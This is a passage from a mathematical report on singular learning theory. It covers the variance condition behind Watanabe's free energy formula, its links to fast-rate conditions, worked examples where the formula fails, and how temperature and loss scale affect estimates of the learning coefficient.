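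When f is unbounded, the inequality fails for large positive t because t + e^(−t) − 1 grows only linearly there. One then needs an extra integrability assumption. Troiani and Murfet include one in their statement of the theorem and observe that it follows from their other assumptions when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

The argument also covers conditional log-likelihoods, because the outcome probabilities sum to one for each input. For a general loss, the mean of exp(−f) need not equal one, and K can be much smaller than E[f²].

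Under the variance condition, K(w) = 0 implies E[f²] = 0, so f(z, w) is zero for almost every sample. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, all optimal parameters must therefore define the same distribution, which Watanabe calls essential uniqueness. For other losses, the optimal parameters must have the same loss on almost every sample, but not necessarily the same predictions. In the earlier hinge-loss example with only positive labels, w = 1 and w = 2 give different scores but both incur zero loss. Essential uniqueness alone does not imply the variance condition, which also restricts how f behaves as w approaches the optimum.

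### Misspecified likelihoods and renormalizability

The identity above fails for a likelihood when the model cannot reproduce the true distribution. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1, while the data have mean 0 and variance 4. Then f = w²/2 − wy, and the mean of exp(−f) is exp(3w²/2), which exceeds one for every w except zero. The variance condition still holds, because K = w²/2 and E[f²] = 4w² + w⁴/4, so the ratio E[f²]/K is about 8 near the optimum instead of 2.

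The example satisfies the condition because it is regular, and the same reasoning, which doesn't require a probability model, applies to any regular loss. Near an isolated optimum with a positive definite Hessian, K(w) is at least a constant times |w − w₀|². If the gradient of the loss has a finite mean square near w₀, then E[f²] is at most another constant times |w − w₀|².

Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, finds that in the misspecified regular case λ is still d/2, while ν is half the trace of IJ⁻¹. J is the Hessian of L at w₀, and I is the matrix of mean products of the loss gradient's components. If the model is realizable, I = J and ν is also d/2. In a regular model, sampling noise lowers the free energy by βν on average in the limit, so misspecification affects the bounded remainder but not the coefficient of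 log n.

That leaves models that are both singular and misspecified. To handle them, Watanabe introduced a condition in his paper on learning curves. Let p₀ be the distribution that the optimal parameters share. The true distribution and the model are renormalizable if

K(w) ≥ A · KL(p₀ ‖ p_w)

for some A > 0 and all w with a small enough divergence KL(p₀ ‖ p_w). In a realizable model the two sides are equal with A = 1. The name comes from physics, where a renormalizable system is one that shows a universal law after a suitable rescaling. The substitution t = n·u^(2k) is such a rescaling.

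Renormalizability leads to a variance bound because p₀ and p_w are both probability distributions. The inequality for t + e^(−t) − 1 gives KL(p₀ ‖ p_w) ≥ B·E₀[f²], where E₀ is the mean over samples from p₀, and so K(w) ≥ AB·E₀[f²]. The samples actually come from the true distribution q, and the variance condition concerns the mean under q. If the ratio q/p₀ never exceeds C, the step from one to the other costs a factor C:

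E[f²] ≤ C · E₀[f²] ≤ (C/AB) · K(w).

If the ratio also stays above a positive constant and f is bounded, the two conditions are equivalent.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, assumes the variance bound directly under the true distribution. He notes that singular, misspecified problems only sometimes satisfy it, and that learning may follow different laws when they do not. This is the version to use for a Gibbs posterior, because a general loss has no p₀ with which to define the KL divergence. Rescaling the loss by a factor s multiplies c by s but does not affect whether the condition holds.

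### A criterion for losses that score predictions

Many losses have the form ℓ(z, w) = ψ(y, h_w(x)), where h_w(x) is the model's prediction for input x and ψ compares it with the target y. For these, one can often check the condition without knowing anything about the parameter space. Assume that:

- the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction, so that changing the prediction by Δ changes the loss by at most M|Δ|;
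- the expected loss given x is strongly convex in the prediction, with second derivative at least μ > 0 over the range of predictions the model can make;
- the optimal parameter w₀ gives the best possible prediction h*(x) for almost every x.

Then E[f²] ≤ (2M²/μ)·K(w) for every w.

For the proof, fix x and let Δ = h_w(x) − h*(x). The Lipschitz assumption gives |f| ≤ M|Δ|, so the mean of f² given x is at most M²Δ². Because h*(x) minimizes a strongly convex function, the mean of f given x is at least (μ/2)Δ². Averaging both bounds over x and eliminating the mean of Δ² shows that the mean of f² is at most 2M²/μ times the mean of f.

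The criterion depends on the parameters only through Δ, so it applies equally to singular and regular models. M may also depend on the sample, provided its mean square given x is bounded.

Squared error needs this last extension, because its slope grows with the distance between y and the prediction. Let y = h*(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance at most σ² for each x. Then

f = (ε − Δ)² − ε² = Δ² − 2εΔ.

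The mean of f is K = E[Δ²], and E[f²] = E[Δ⁴] + 4E[ε²Δ²]. If |Δ| never exceeds D, then E[f²] is at most (D² + 4σ²)·K. The noise needs a finite variance for this bound, but it does not have to be Gaussian or symmetric. Watanabe's assumptions for step 3 require more finite moments.

For logistic loss with labels ±1, the prediction is a logit, the log odds of the positive label. The slope of the loss in the logit is at most 1 in absolute value. If all logits lie between −B and B, the expected second derivative of the loss is at least 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). The criterion therefore holds with constant 2(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), which grows exponentially in B.

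This figure is pessimistic. Logistic loss is a conditional log-likelihood, and a model that contains the best logit for every input is realizable, so the argument from probabilities that sum to one applies with |f| ≤ 2B. That argument gives a constant that grows only linearly in B.

| Largest logit B | Constant from strong convexity | Constant from probabilities that sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
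| 5 | 301 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 44,057 | 21.1 |

Both arguments prove the condition for any fixed B. The difference between their bounds matters at realistic sample sizes, since a large c means large fluctuations around the mean. Only the weaker bound applies to a loss that does not come from a probability model.

Absolute error is such a loss. Its slope is at most 1, and with Gaussian noise the second derivative found earlier gives a constant of about 2.5σ near the optimum. If the noise density vanishes at zero, as in the earlier example with density |s|, strong convexity fails, and so does the variance condition.

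The same constant 2M²/μ holds when the model does not contain the best prediction, provided that the functions h_w form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the model. Moving from h_{w₀} towards another function in the set then cannot lower the population loss to first order, so by strong convexity the loss rises by at least (μ/2)·E[Δ²], where Δ is now measured from h_{w₀}.

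The model w₁w₂x has this property because its functions are all the multiples cx with |c| ≤ 1, which form a convex set even though the parametrization is singular. When it is trained with squared error on targets that depend nonlinearly on x, the model is both singular and misspecified, but it still satisfies the variance condition. Networks with a fixed number of hidden units do not usually form a convex set, and neither do matrices whose rank is capped below full rank, so the third assumption is a real restriction for these models.

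### The same condition in the theory of fast learning rates

Statisticians reached the same inequality by asking how quickly the excess loss of a learned predictor shrinks with n. In unfavourable problems it shrinks like 1/√n, and in favourable ones like 1/n, which the literature calls a fast rate. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, compare the conditions that various researchers had proposed for fast rates. One of them, the Bernstein condition, requires

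E[f²] ≤ B · K(w)^κ

for all w, with an exponent κ between 0 and 1. The variance condition is the case κ = 1, restricted to the neighbourhood of the optimum.

Learning is slower when the exponent κ is smaller. The standard deviation of nK_n is about √(nK^κ), which equals the mean nK when K is about n^(−1/(2−κ)). Parameters with a smaller excess loss than this are hard to tell apart from the optimum. Van Erven and colleagues cite the same rate for classification under the Bernstein condition. For κ = 1/2 the rate is n^(−2/3), which Watanabe found by direct calculation in an example that is not renormalizable.

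The central condition, which van Erven and colleagues use to unify the field, requires that for some η > 0 and all w,

E[exp(−ηf(z, w))] ≤ 1.

For a realizable log-likelihood and η = 1, the two sides are equal. They also report Li's 1999 result that, for log loss, η = 1 still works in a misspecified model whose densities form a convex set. In the misspecified normal example above, η = 1 fails, but any η up to 1/4 works.

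Watanabe's argument for realizable likelihoods works almost unchanged under the central condition. Substituting t = ηf into the inequality t + e^(−t) − 1 ≥ Bt² and taking means gives ηK(w) ≥ Bη²·E[f²], because exp(−ηf) has a mean of at most one. The variance condition therefore holds with constant 1/(Bη). For a bounded loss, the argument needs only some scale η at which exp(−ηf) has a mean of at most one, rather than probabilities that sum to exactly one.

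The converse is also short. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) uses the inequality e^s − s − 1 ≤ s², valid for s up to about 1.79, to show that

log E[exp(−ηf)] ≤ η²·E[f²] − ηK(w)

when η is small enough for a bounded f. Under the variance condition the right-hand side is at most −η(1 − cη)·K(w), which is not positive if η ≤ 1/c. For bounded losses, then, the Bernstein condition with κ = 1 and the central condition are equivalent.

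With unbounded losses they come apart in both directions, as van Erven and colleagues emphasize. The Bernstein condition restricts large values of f of either sign, whereas the central condition restricts only large negative ones. Squared error illustrates both cases:

- If the noise has a finite variance but tails like a power law, the variance condition holds. The mean of exp(−ηf) is infinite for every η > 0 as soon as Δ is not zero, so the central condition fails.
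- If the model predicts wx, the target is exactly zero, and x² has a finite mean but an infinite variance, then f = w²x² is never negative. The central condition holds for every η, but E[f²] is infinite.

In the second case, nK_n(w) is w² times the sum of the x_i², so by the law of large numbers the free energy formula holds with λ = 1/2. The variance condition is therefore sufficient for the formula but not necessary. The formula can hold without it when the loss difference is never negative.

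The link with fast rates also gives a proof of the formula that avoids resolving f, at least for high temperatures (small β). The proof assumes that f is bounded, that the variance condition holds for all w, and that K obeys the volume law. When f is bounded, a variance condition that holds near the optimum also holds for all w with a larger c.

To bound I_n from below, keep only the parameters with K(w) < 1/n, which have prior probability V(1/n). On this set nK_n(w) has a mean square of at most c + 1. By Jensen's inequality, I_n is at least V(1/n) times a factor that stays away from zero in probability. To bound I_n from above, take its mean over the samples. The inequality for log E[exp(−ηf)], with η = β, gives

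E[I_n] ≤ ∫ exp(−nβ(1 − cβ)K(w)) φ(w) dw,

which is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) for every β < 1/c that is also small enough for the inequality. By Markov's inequality, I_n is unlikely to exceed its mean by a large factor. The two bounds together give the free energy formula with its O_P(1) remainder.

This argument needs no derivatives of the loss, so it covers cases that Watanabe's proof does not. One such case is the earlier threshold classifier, which predicts the sign of x − w, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Its 0–1 loss has jumps, so steps 2 and 3 cannot be used. The square of f is 1 wherever the classifier disagrees with the optimal one, and the mean of f there is 1/2, so c = 2. For β < 1/2 the free energy is nβL_n(w₀) + log n + O_P(1), which matches the learning coefficient of 1 found earlier.

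The restriction on β excludes the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For a realizable log-likelihood, E[exp(−f)] equals one at every w, so at β = 1 the mean of I_n is one for every n and the upper bound is uninformative. At that temperature, the proof requires analyzing the noise directly, as Watanabe does with the process ξ_n.

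## Losses for which the formula fails

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists "a mild variance bound" among the conditions of the free energy theorem. A realizable likelihood satisfies this bound almost automatically, but other losses can violate it in ordinary-looking one-parameter problems. When the bound fails, the free energy contains a term that grows like a power of n and dominates λ log n. The formula can also fail when the bound holds, if no finite parameter minimizes the loss. Numbers below without a named author are this report's own calculations, all with β = 1.

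### A target at the centre of curvature

The earlier example from Watanabe's paper on learning curves, with λ = 1/4, uses normal densities, but it is easier to picture with squared loss. The samples are points (x, y) in the plane with independent standard normal coordinates. The model predicts the point (a, √(1 − a² + a⁴)), and the loss is half the squared distance from the sample to the prediction. The mean of the samples is the origin, and the squared distance from the origin to the prediction is 1 + a⁴, so K(a) = a⁴/2 and the only optimal parameter is a = 0.

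Near a = 0 the curve follows the unit circle around the origin very closely, so moving along it hardly changes the distance to the origin, but it changes the distance to an individual sample in proportion to a. If x is positive, a small increase in a brings the prediction closer to the sample. The mean of f² is therefore close to a², and its ratio to K grows like 2/a² near the optimum, so no constant c can bound it.

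To leading order, the total loss difference is

nK_n(a) ≈ na⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ,

where ξ is the sum of the x_i divided by √n, a standard normal variable. The right-hand side is smallest at a* = (ξ/2√n)^(1/3), where it equals

−(3/2)·2^(−4/3)·|ξ|^(4/3)·n^(1/3) ≈ −0.60·|ξ|^(4/3)·n^(1/3).

Since |ξ|^(4/3) has mean 0.83, this term averages −0.49 n^(1/3). At n = 1,000,000 that is about −49, while λ log n is 3.5. The approximation omits the noise in the y_i, which adds a term with mean close to zero and a standard deviation of about 3 at this sample size.

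The posterior is a narrow bell around a*. For ξ = 1 and n = one million, its centre is 0.079 and its standard deviation is 0.005, so the optimal parameter a = 0 lies about fifteen standard deviations away. The learning coefficient measures the volume of the parameters with K(a) < 1/n (here |a| < 0.038), but the posterior gives these parameters almost no probability. The coefficient of log n in the free energy also changes from ¼ to ⅓, because the width of the bell shrinks like n^(−1/3).

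The average excess loss of a parameter drawn from this posterior has the n^(−2/3) rate mentioned earlier. Watanabe's paper gives the constant as 0.415, but substituting its formula for a* gives 0.165. The printed result omits a factor of 2^(−4/3), though the rate is correct. The singular fluctuation ν is no longer finite, because n times the posterior variance of a sample's loss grows like n^(1/3). One of Watanabe's general relations still holds, namely that the expected loss on new samples exceeds the expected loss on the training samples by β times the posterior variance of a sample's loss, up to an error smaller than n^(−2/3).

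The formula can also be inaccurate at finite sample sizes when the mean is only close to the centre of curvature, which does not require the coincidence of an exact match. Suppose the mean is (0, c) for a small positive c. Then K is about ca²/2 near the optimum, the model is regular, and the formula holds with λ = 1/2. However, the formula's bounded remainder is large, because noise lowers the free energy by an average of 1/(2c) in the limit, or 50 when c = 0.01. The average reduction approaches this limit only when n is well above 1/c³, which is one million for the same c. At much smaller sample sizes, the n^(1/3) term describes the free energy better.

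If the mean moves to the other side of the origin, to (0, −0.02), a = 0 is no longer optimal, and two optimal parameters appear near a = 0.1 and a = −0.1. They have the same population loss but predict different points.

### Two optima that predict differently

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, analyze likelihoods with finitely many optimal distributions. They assume that the parameter set is compact and splits into one region for each optimal distribution, and that the variance condition holds inside each region. Watanabe's formula then applies to each region separately, and the total free energy is close to the smallest regional free energy.

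All the optima have the same population loss. Their empirical losses differ by amounts of order 1/√n, so the terms nL_n(w_i) differ by amounts of order √n. Averaging over samples, Nagayasu and Watanabe obtain

E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

For each optimum, a normal variable describes how far its empirical loss falls below the population loss. These variables are correlated, and the constant μ is the mean of the largest. With two optima, μ = √(V/2π), where V is the variance of the difference between their losses on one sample. The coefficient λ̂ averages the regions' learning coefficients, weighting each by the probability that its region's optimum has the smallest empirical loss, and m̂ averages the multiplicities with the same weights.

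The learning coefficient has little influence here. Suppose that one optimum has an LLC of 1/2, the other has an LLC of 1, and V = 1. If both predicted the same distribution, the posterior would concentrate on the first as n grew. But they predict different distributions, so at n = one million their total empirical losses differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1,000, while their penalties differ by only 6.9. Each optimum therefore receives nearly all the posterior probability on about half of all data sets.

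Nagayasu and Watanabe test the formula on a small regression problem. The input x is uniform on [−2, 2], and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. The true function rises from 0 to 1 between x = −2 and x = −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The model is a single sigmoid in ax + b, which is monotone, so it can fit the rise or the fall but not both. The two optima, (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), are equally good, and each is regular with λ = 1.

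For six sample sizes from 100 to 600, they averaged the free energy over at least 10,000 simulated data sets and subtracted the formula without its remainder. The difference stayed roughly constant, as expected if the remainder is bounded. Numerical integration with their optimal parameters gives μ ≈ 1.8, so at n = 600 the term −μ√n is about −43, whereas log n is 6.4. An error in the √n term would have been easy to see at these sample sizes. The paper gives a uniform prior on [0, 20] for a, but this is presumably a misprint, because that prior would exclude the optimum at −5.13 and remove the √n term.

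The same thing happens with squared loss in a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Let y be standard normal, let the prediction θ lie in [−2, −1] or [1, 2] with a uniform prior, and let the loss be (y − θ)². The optimal predictions are 1 and −1. Their total losses on n samples are

Σy_i² + n − 2Σy_i and Σy_i² + n + 2Σy_i,

so the smaller one contains the term −2|Σy_i|, which averages −1.6√n. At n = 10,000 this is −160. The learning coefficient is 1, because K = θ² − 1 rises linearly from the edge of each interval, and λ log n is 9.2.

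If the y_i add up to 100, a typical sum for 10,000 samples, the posterior favours the interval [1, 2] by a factor of about e^400. A second data set of the same size is equally likely to favour the other interval just as strongly. Within [1, 2] alone, the variance condition holds and the free energy follows Watanabe's formula with λ = 1. The local learning coefficient still describes the posterior inside a region, but it doesn't determine which region the posterior concentrates in.

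None of this depends on having a likelihood. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Minimum Empirical Risk* derives limiting distributions on the √n scale for the smallest empirical loss, including cases where the loss is discontinuous. Under 0–1 loss, the two classifiers mentioned earlier, which each err on a different tenth of the inputs, have a loss difference with variance 0.2. At n = 10,000, choosing the one with the lower empirical loss lowers the free energy by about 18 on average.

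For a likelihood, Nagayasu and Watanabe also find that the average prediction loss is L(w₀) − μ/(2√n), provided that it has an asymptotic expansion, so predictions are slightly better than those of the best parameter. This gain comes from the rare data sets, a fraction of order 1/√n, on which the optima have nearly equal empirical losses. On these data sets the posterior averages both predictive distributions, and the average has a lower log loss than either one. A small-V calculation of this effect gives exactly μ/(2√n). Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the gain to the posterior selecting the optimum closest to the sample, but selection alone cannot explain it because every optimum has the same expected loss on a new sample.

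### A threshold where the labels are uncertain

Equally good parameters can also give different losses on individual samples when the optima form a continuum rather than a discrete set, as can happen with a classifier's threshold. *Gibbs posterior inference on the minimum clinically important difference* (Syring and Martin, 2015) studies a classifier threshold from medicine. The input x is a diagnostic measurement, the label y records whether the patient felt the treatment helped, and the aim is to find the cutoff θ that best predicts y from x. Syring and Martin put the 0–1 loss directly into a Gibbs posterior for θ to avoid modelling the joint distribution of x and y.

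The best cutoff θ* is the point where η(x), the probability of a positive label at x, crosses one half. In the earlier threshold example with a quarter of the labels flipped, η jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at the cutoff, and the free energy formula holds. In a medical application, η would probably change continuously instead. Patients near the cutoff are then almost equally likely to have either label, so moving the cutoff a little changes the predictions for many of them but hardly changes the error rate.

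Syring and Martin measure this by an exponent γ, requiring η to differ from one half by at least a constant times |x − θ*|^γ near the cutoff. They prove that the Gibbs posterior then concentrates within a distance of order n^(−1/(1+2γ)) of θ*. The rate is 1/n when η jumps at the cutoff (γ = 0) and n^(−1/3) when η crosses one half with a nonzero slope (γ = 1).

For example, let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and η(x) = (1 + x)/2, so that θ* = 0. Then K(θ) = θ²/4, which gives λ = 1/2. The classifiers with cutoffs 0 and θ disagree on a fraction |θ|/2 of inputs, and f² is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. The ratio of the mean of f² to K is therefore 2/|θ|, which is again unbounded as θ approaches 0.

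As the cutoff moves away from zero, each sample it passes adds 1 to the total loss or subtracts 1 from it. Near zero these steps are almost fair coin flips, so the total behaves like a random walk with a slight upward drift:

nK_n(θ) ≈ nθ²/4 − √(n/2)·W(θ),

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, running in both directions from zero. Janson, Louchard and Martin-Löf (2010), in *The maximum of Brownian motion with parabolic drift*, show that the maximum of aW(t) − bt² has the same distribution as (a⁴/2b)^(1/3) times a fixed random variable M, whose mean they compute as 0.996. Here the noise term is −(n/2)^(1/3)·M. At n = one million it averages −79, while λ log n is 6.9.

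The general theory in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) covers this scaling. Kim and Pollard obtain a Gaussian limit by magnifying the parameter by n^(1/3) and the fluctuations of the empirical measure by n^(2/3). Differences in average loss are then of order n^(−2/3), and multiplying them by n gives the n^(1/3) in the free energy. *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mohammadi and van de Geer, 2005) studies the minimizer of the empirical 0–1 loss for families of classifiers with any finite number of parameters.

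The simulations by Syring and Martin are consistent with the slow rate. They drew data from four distributions whose η has a nonzero slope at the cutoff, and rescaled the loss in each data set to get interval estimates with the right coverage. When n grew from 250 to 1,000, the standard deviation of the posterior mean fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. The factor would be 1.59 under cube-root scaling and 2 under the usual square-root scaling.

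They also remark that the unscaled posterior tends to be very narrow, so its centre largely determines how fast it approaches θ*. In the random-walk picture, it is narrow because the total loss has typically risen by several units once the cutoff is more than a few samples from the empirical minimum on either side. At fixed β the posterior is therefore typically only about 1/n wide, although its centre is at a distance of order n^(−1/3) from θ*. The width contributes log n to the free energy, twice what λ = 1/2 predicts.

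### The order of the noise term

A single calculation gives the order of the noise term in these examples. Suppose that the mean of f² behaves like K^κ near the optimum, where κ is the exponent in the Bernstein condition. As in the theory of fast rates, the mean and standard deviation of nK_n are then equal when K is about n^(−1/(2−κ)). At that excess loss, both are of order

n^((1−κ)/(2−κ)).

Noise can lower the free energy most near the value of K where the noise and the mean are about equal, since both are smaller at smaller K and the mean outweighs the noise at larger K. The reduction can be of order n⁰ for κ = 1, where the variance condition holds, n^(1/3) for κ = 1/2, and n^(1/2) for κ = 0.

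The heuristic also covers the earlier example of absolute error for the model abx, with targets of density |s| on [−1, 1]. In that example, K = |ab|³/3 and the mean of f² is close to a²b², so κ = 2/3 and the predicted order is n^(1/4). Minimizing the total loss difference directly gives −⅔|ξ|^(3/2)·n^(1/4), again with ξ standard normal.

| Example | K near the optimum | Mean of f² | κ | Noise term | Its average at n = 1,000,000 | λ log n |
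|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, density \|s\| | \|ab\|³/3 | a²b² | 2/3 | n^(1/4) | −18 | 4.6 |
| Target at centre of curvature | a⁴/2 | a² | 1/2 | n^(1/3) | −49 | 3.5 |
| Threshold, 0–1 loss | θ²/4 | \|θ\|/2 | 1/2 | n^(1/3) | −79 | 6.9 |
| Predictions 1 and −1, squared loss | 0 at both optima | 16 between them | 0 | n^(1/2) | −1,600 | 13.8 |

For classification when the model contains the best possible classifier, van Erven and colleagues identify the Bernstein condition with Tsybakov's condition, whose exponent is κ/(1−κ). In the threshold problem, κ = 1/(1+γ), and the heuristic gives the same rate that Syring and Martin proved, n^(−1/(1+2γ)). *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) also allows κ = 0, where the condition requires only that f have a bounded second moment. Every bounded loss satisfies this, so the worst order the heuristic predicts for a bounded loss is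 √n.

The excess loss in a particular problem may be smaller than the n^(−1/(2−κ)) in this calculation. For example, with the two predictions 1 and −1, the posterior always lies close to one of the optima, so its excess loss is of order 1/n even though the free energy contains a √n term.

The calculation treats the noise at one parameter value at a time. In a model with many parameters, the largest fluctuation among parameter values with similar K may exceed the typical one, so the calculation is only a heuristic for neural networks.

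Half of the free energy formula needs no variance condition at all. The earlier lower bound on I_n applied Jensen's inequality to the parameters with K(w) < 1/n. At each of them nK_n has a mean below 1, whatever the variance of f. For any loss that obeys the volume law, therefore,

E[F_n] ≤ nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

When the variance condition fails, λ still gives an upper bound on the average free energy, but the true value can be far below it. The posterior can also concentrate on parameters outside the set whose volume λ measures.

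### A minimum at infinity

The remaining failure occurs when no optimal parameter exists, and it does not depend on sampling noise. Suppose every label is positive and the model has one parameter, the logit w. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−w)) on every sample, so L_n = L exactly. This loss approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. The same can happen in larger models whenever the input determines the label, for example when preference labels contain no disagreement. Troiani and Murfet's restatement of Watanabe's theorem rules this out by assuming a compact parameter set.

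One can still measure the excess loss K(w) from its limit of zero. For large w, K(w) is about e^(−w), so K(w) < ε when w exceeds about log(1/ε). The volume V(ε) is then the prior probability of logits this large, so the tail of the prior determines the free energy.

| Prior on w | Leading growth of −log Z(n) | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | ½(log n)² | 34.4 | 77.4 |
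| Exponential, density 3e^(−3w) | 3 log n | 25.8 | 39.7 |
| Exponential, density ½e^(−w/2) | ½ log n | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Cauchy | log log n | 3.4 | 3.8 |

With a normal prior, no learning coefficient exists because the volume shrinks faster than any power of ε. Fitting λ log n to the free energy would give a λ of about 7 near n = 10,000 and about 11 near n = one million, even though the model has only one parameter. The free energy also converges slowly to its leading term, ½(log n)², which alone would give 42 and 95 at these two sample sizes instead of the values in the table.

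With an exponential prior, the volume law holds and λ equals the prior's decay rate, so changing that rate changes λ even when the model, loss and data stay the same. In a compact problem, by contrast, any two priors with densities bounded above and away from zero give the same λ, by the argument behind the comparison rule. The Cauchy prior has such heavy tails that V(ε) shrinks only like 1/log(1/ε), which corresponds to λ = 0.

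Restricting w to an interval [−B, B] restores the assumptions of the theorem. The minimum is then at the edge, w = B, and K is about e^(−B)·(B − w) near it. Under a uniform prior, λ = 1, which is more than half the parameter count because the minimum is on the boundary. The choice of B still matters at realistic sample sizes because the formula becomes accurate only when n is well above e^B, which is about 22,000 for B = 10 and about 500 million for B = 20. With B = 20 and n = one million, the free energy exceeds nL(B) by only about 2, although λ log n is 13.8.

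## Temperature, loss scale and estimating the learning coefficient

Multiplying a general loss by a constant has the same effect on the Gibbs posterior as multiplying β by that constant, as in the earlier example of dollars and cents. By the comparison rule, neither change affects λ or m. The noise-free integral of exp(−nβK) against the prior depends on n and β only through their product, so it is the same for 10,000 samples at β = 1 as for 100,000 samples at β = 0.1.

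The two cases differ when there is sampling noise. The exponent in the last step of Watanabe's proof is −βt + β√t·ξ. Substituting s = βt gives −s + √β·√s·ξ, so the noise term is multiplied by √β. For a fixed nβ, using more data and a smaller β therefore gives a result closer to the noise-free one.

### A simpler region against a better one

The choice of β does affect the sample size at which the posterior moves from a simpler region to a more accurate one, the trade-off introduced earlier. Suppose the best loss in region A exceeds the best loss in region B by δL, while B's local learning coefficient exceeds A's by δλ. Ignoring sampling noise, multiplicities and bounded terms, the two regions have equal free energy when

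nβ·δL = δλ·log(nβ).

For δL = 0.01 and δλ = 10, the solution is nβ ≈ 9,100. The posterior moves from A to B near n = 9,100 if β = 1, and near n = 91,000 if β = 0.1. Recording the loss in cents instead of dollars lowers the nominal switching point at β = 1 to 91 samples. Elliott and colleagues derive the same equation for regret at β = 1 and call its solution the critical data set size.

The switch is fairly quick. At β = 1, the odds go from 20:1 in favour of A to 20:1 in favour of B over about 670 samples. If the bounded terms favour A by an extra 10 units of free energy, the crossing moves from 9,100 to about 10,200 samples. Elliott and colleagues note that a change of prior can delay or remove a transition.

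Sampling noise may matter more. The difference in total loss between the two best points has standard deviation √(nV), where V is the variance of the difference on one sample. If B contains an optimal parameter and the variance condition holds at A's best point with c = 2, then V is at most 0.02. At n = 9,100, the standard deviation is then at most 13.5, while the mean difference is 91. If V = 1, the standard deviation is 95, so the sample size at which the switch happens can vary widely between data sets.

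When both regions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has lower free energy by δλ·log(nβ). In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. They propose that training moves from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. Because the data set stays fixed during training, the free energy indicates which solution has more posterior probability, but not when the optimizer will find it.

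Cullen and colleagues also derive LLCs for a network with one hidden layer of H squaring units, d inputs and p outputs, trained with squared error. At a generic solution the LLC is H(d + p − 1)/2, as long as the network is not too wide. Half the parameter count is H(d + p)/2, so singularity lowers the LLC by only ½ per hidden unit. With d = 194, p = 97 and H = 10, the LLC is 1,450 instead of 1,455. A much lower LLC requires a special solution, for example one in which several units duplicate one another.

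A lower LLC means a solution is easier for a particular model to represent, but the function itself may not be simpler. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that predicts w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity has an LLC of 1/2, so the posterior favours the lookup table when both fit equally well.

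### Choosing β for a Gibbs posterior

The coherence theorem of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker does not determine β, because an update by exp(−βf) is coherent for every β. Elliott and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem as singling out β = 1.

One way to set the scale is to choose it so that a 95% posterior interval contains the best parameter in 95% of data sets. Syring and Martin rescaled their loss for this purpose. In a regular model with one parameter, the Gibbs posterior has variance 1/(nβJ), where J is the second derivative of L at the optimum. Across data sets, the parameter with the lowest empirical loss has variance I/(nJ²), where I is the mean square of the loss gradient at the optimum. The two variances are equal when β = J/I. In the earlier normal model that assumes variance 1 when the data have variance 4, J = 1 and I = 4, so β = 1/4. With several parameters, a single β generally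 cannot match the whole covariance matrix.

Another approach is to make β small enough to satisfy the central condition, which controls the excess loss of the learned predictor instead of the coverage of intervals. In the normal example the largest such β is also 1/4, but the two criteria can give different results. For squared error with power-law noise of finite variance, J/I is positive, but no β > 0 satisfies the central condition.

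### Estimating λ from posterior samples

Consider the density proportional to exp(−sK(w))φ(w), with s = nβ, and let Z(s) be its normalizing integral. Differentiating log Z(s) gives the mean of K under this density:

mean of K = −(d/ds) log Z(s).

Since Z(s) is close to a constant times s^(−λ)(log s)^(m−1), it follows that

s · (mean of K) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log s.

The average excess loss, multiplied by nβ, therefore estimates λ. For K = |w|^q, integration by parts gives an estimate of 1/q, apart from a negligible boundary term. This gives the correct values of 1/2 for K = w² and 1/4 for K = w⁴. The estimate converges more slowly when m > 1. For K = w₁²w₂², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, it is 0.39 at s = 1,000 and only 0.44 at s = 1,000,000.

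With real data, L_n replaces L and a trained parameter w* replaces the unknown optimum. This gives the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

λ̂ = nβ · (posterior mean of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The temperature comes from Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which approximates the free energy at β = 1 without computing the normalizing integral. The derivative of the free energy with respect to β is the posterior mean of nL_n, and the free energy is zero at β = 0. The free energy at β = 1 is therefore the average of these posterior means over β from 0 to 1, so it equals the posterior mean at some β in between. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, restate Watanabe's result that this β is unique and equals 1/log n to leading order. This is because the posterior mean of nL_n is about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β,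 which matches the free energy when 1/β = log n. For estimating λ alone, other sequences of β also work if β tends to zero while nβ tends to infinity.

Because the noise has weight √β, the error of the estimate can be of order 1/√(log n). This quantity is 0.33 at n = 10,000 and 0.27 at n = one million, so extra data helps very little. The estimate also depends on the choice of w*. For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, λ̂ is exactly 1/2 if w* minimizes the empirical loss, but if w* is the true mean, λ̂ averages (1 − β)/2, which is 0.45 at n = 10,000. Lau and colleagues worried that fitting w* and estimating λ on the same data might cause errors, but saw no adverse effect in their experiments.

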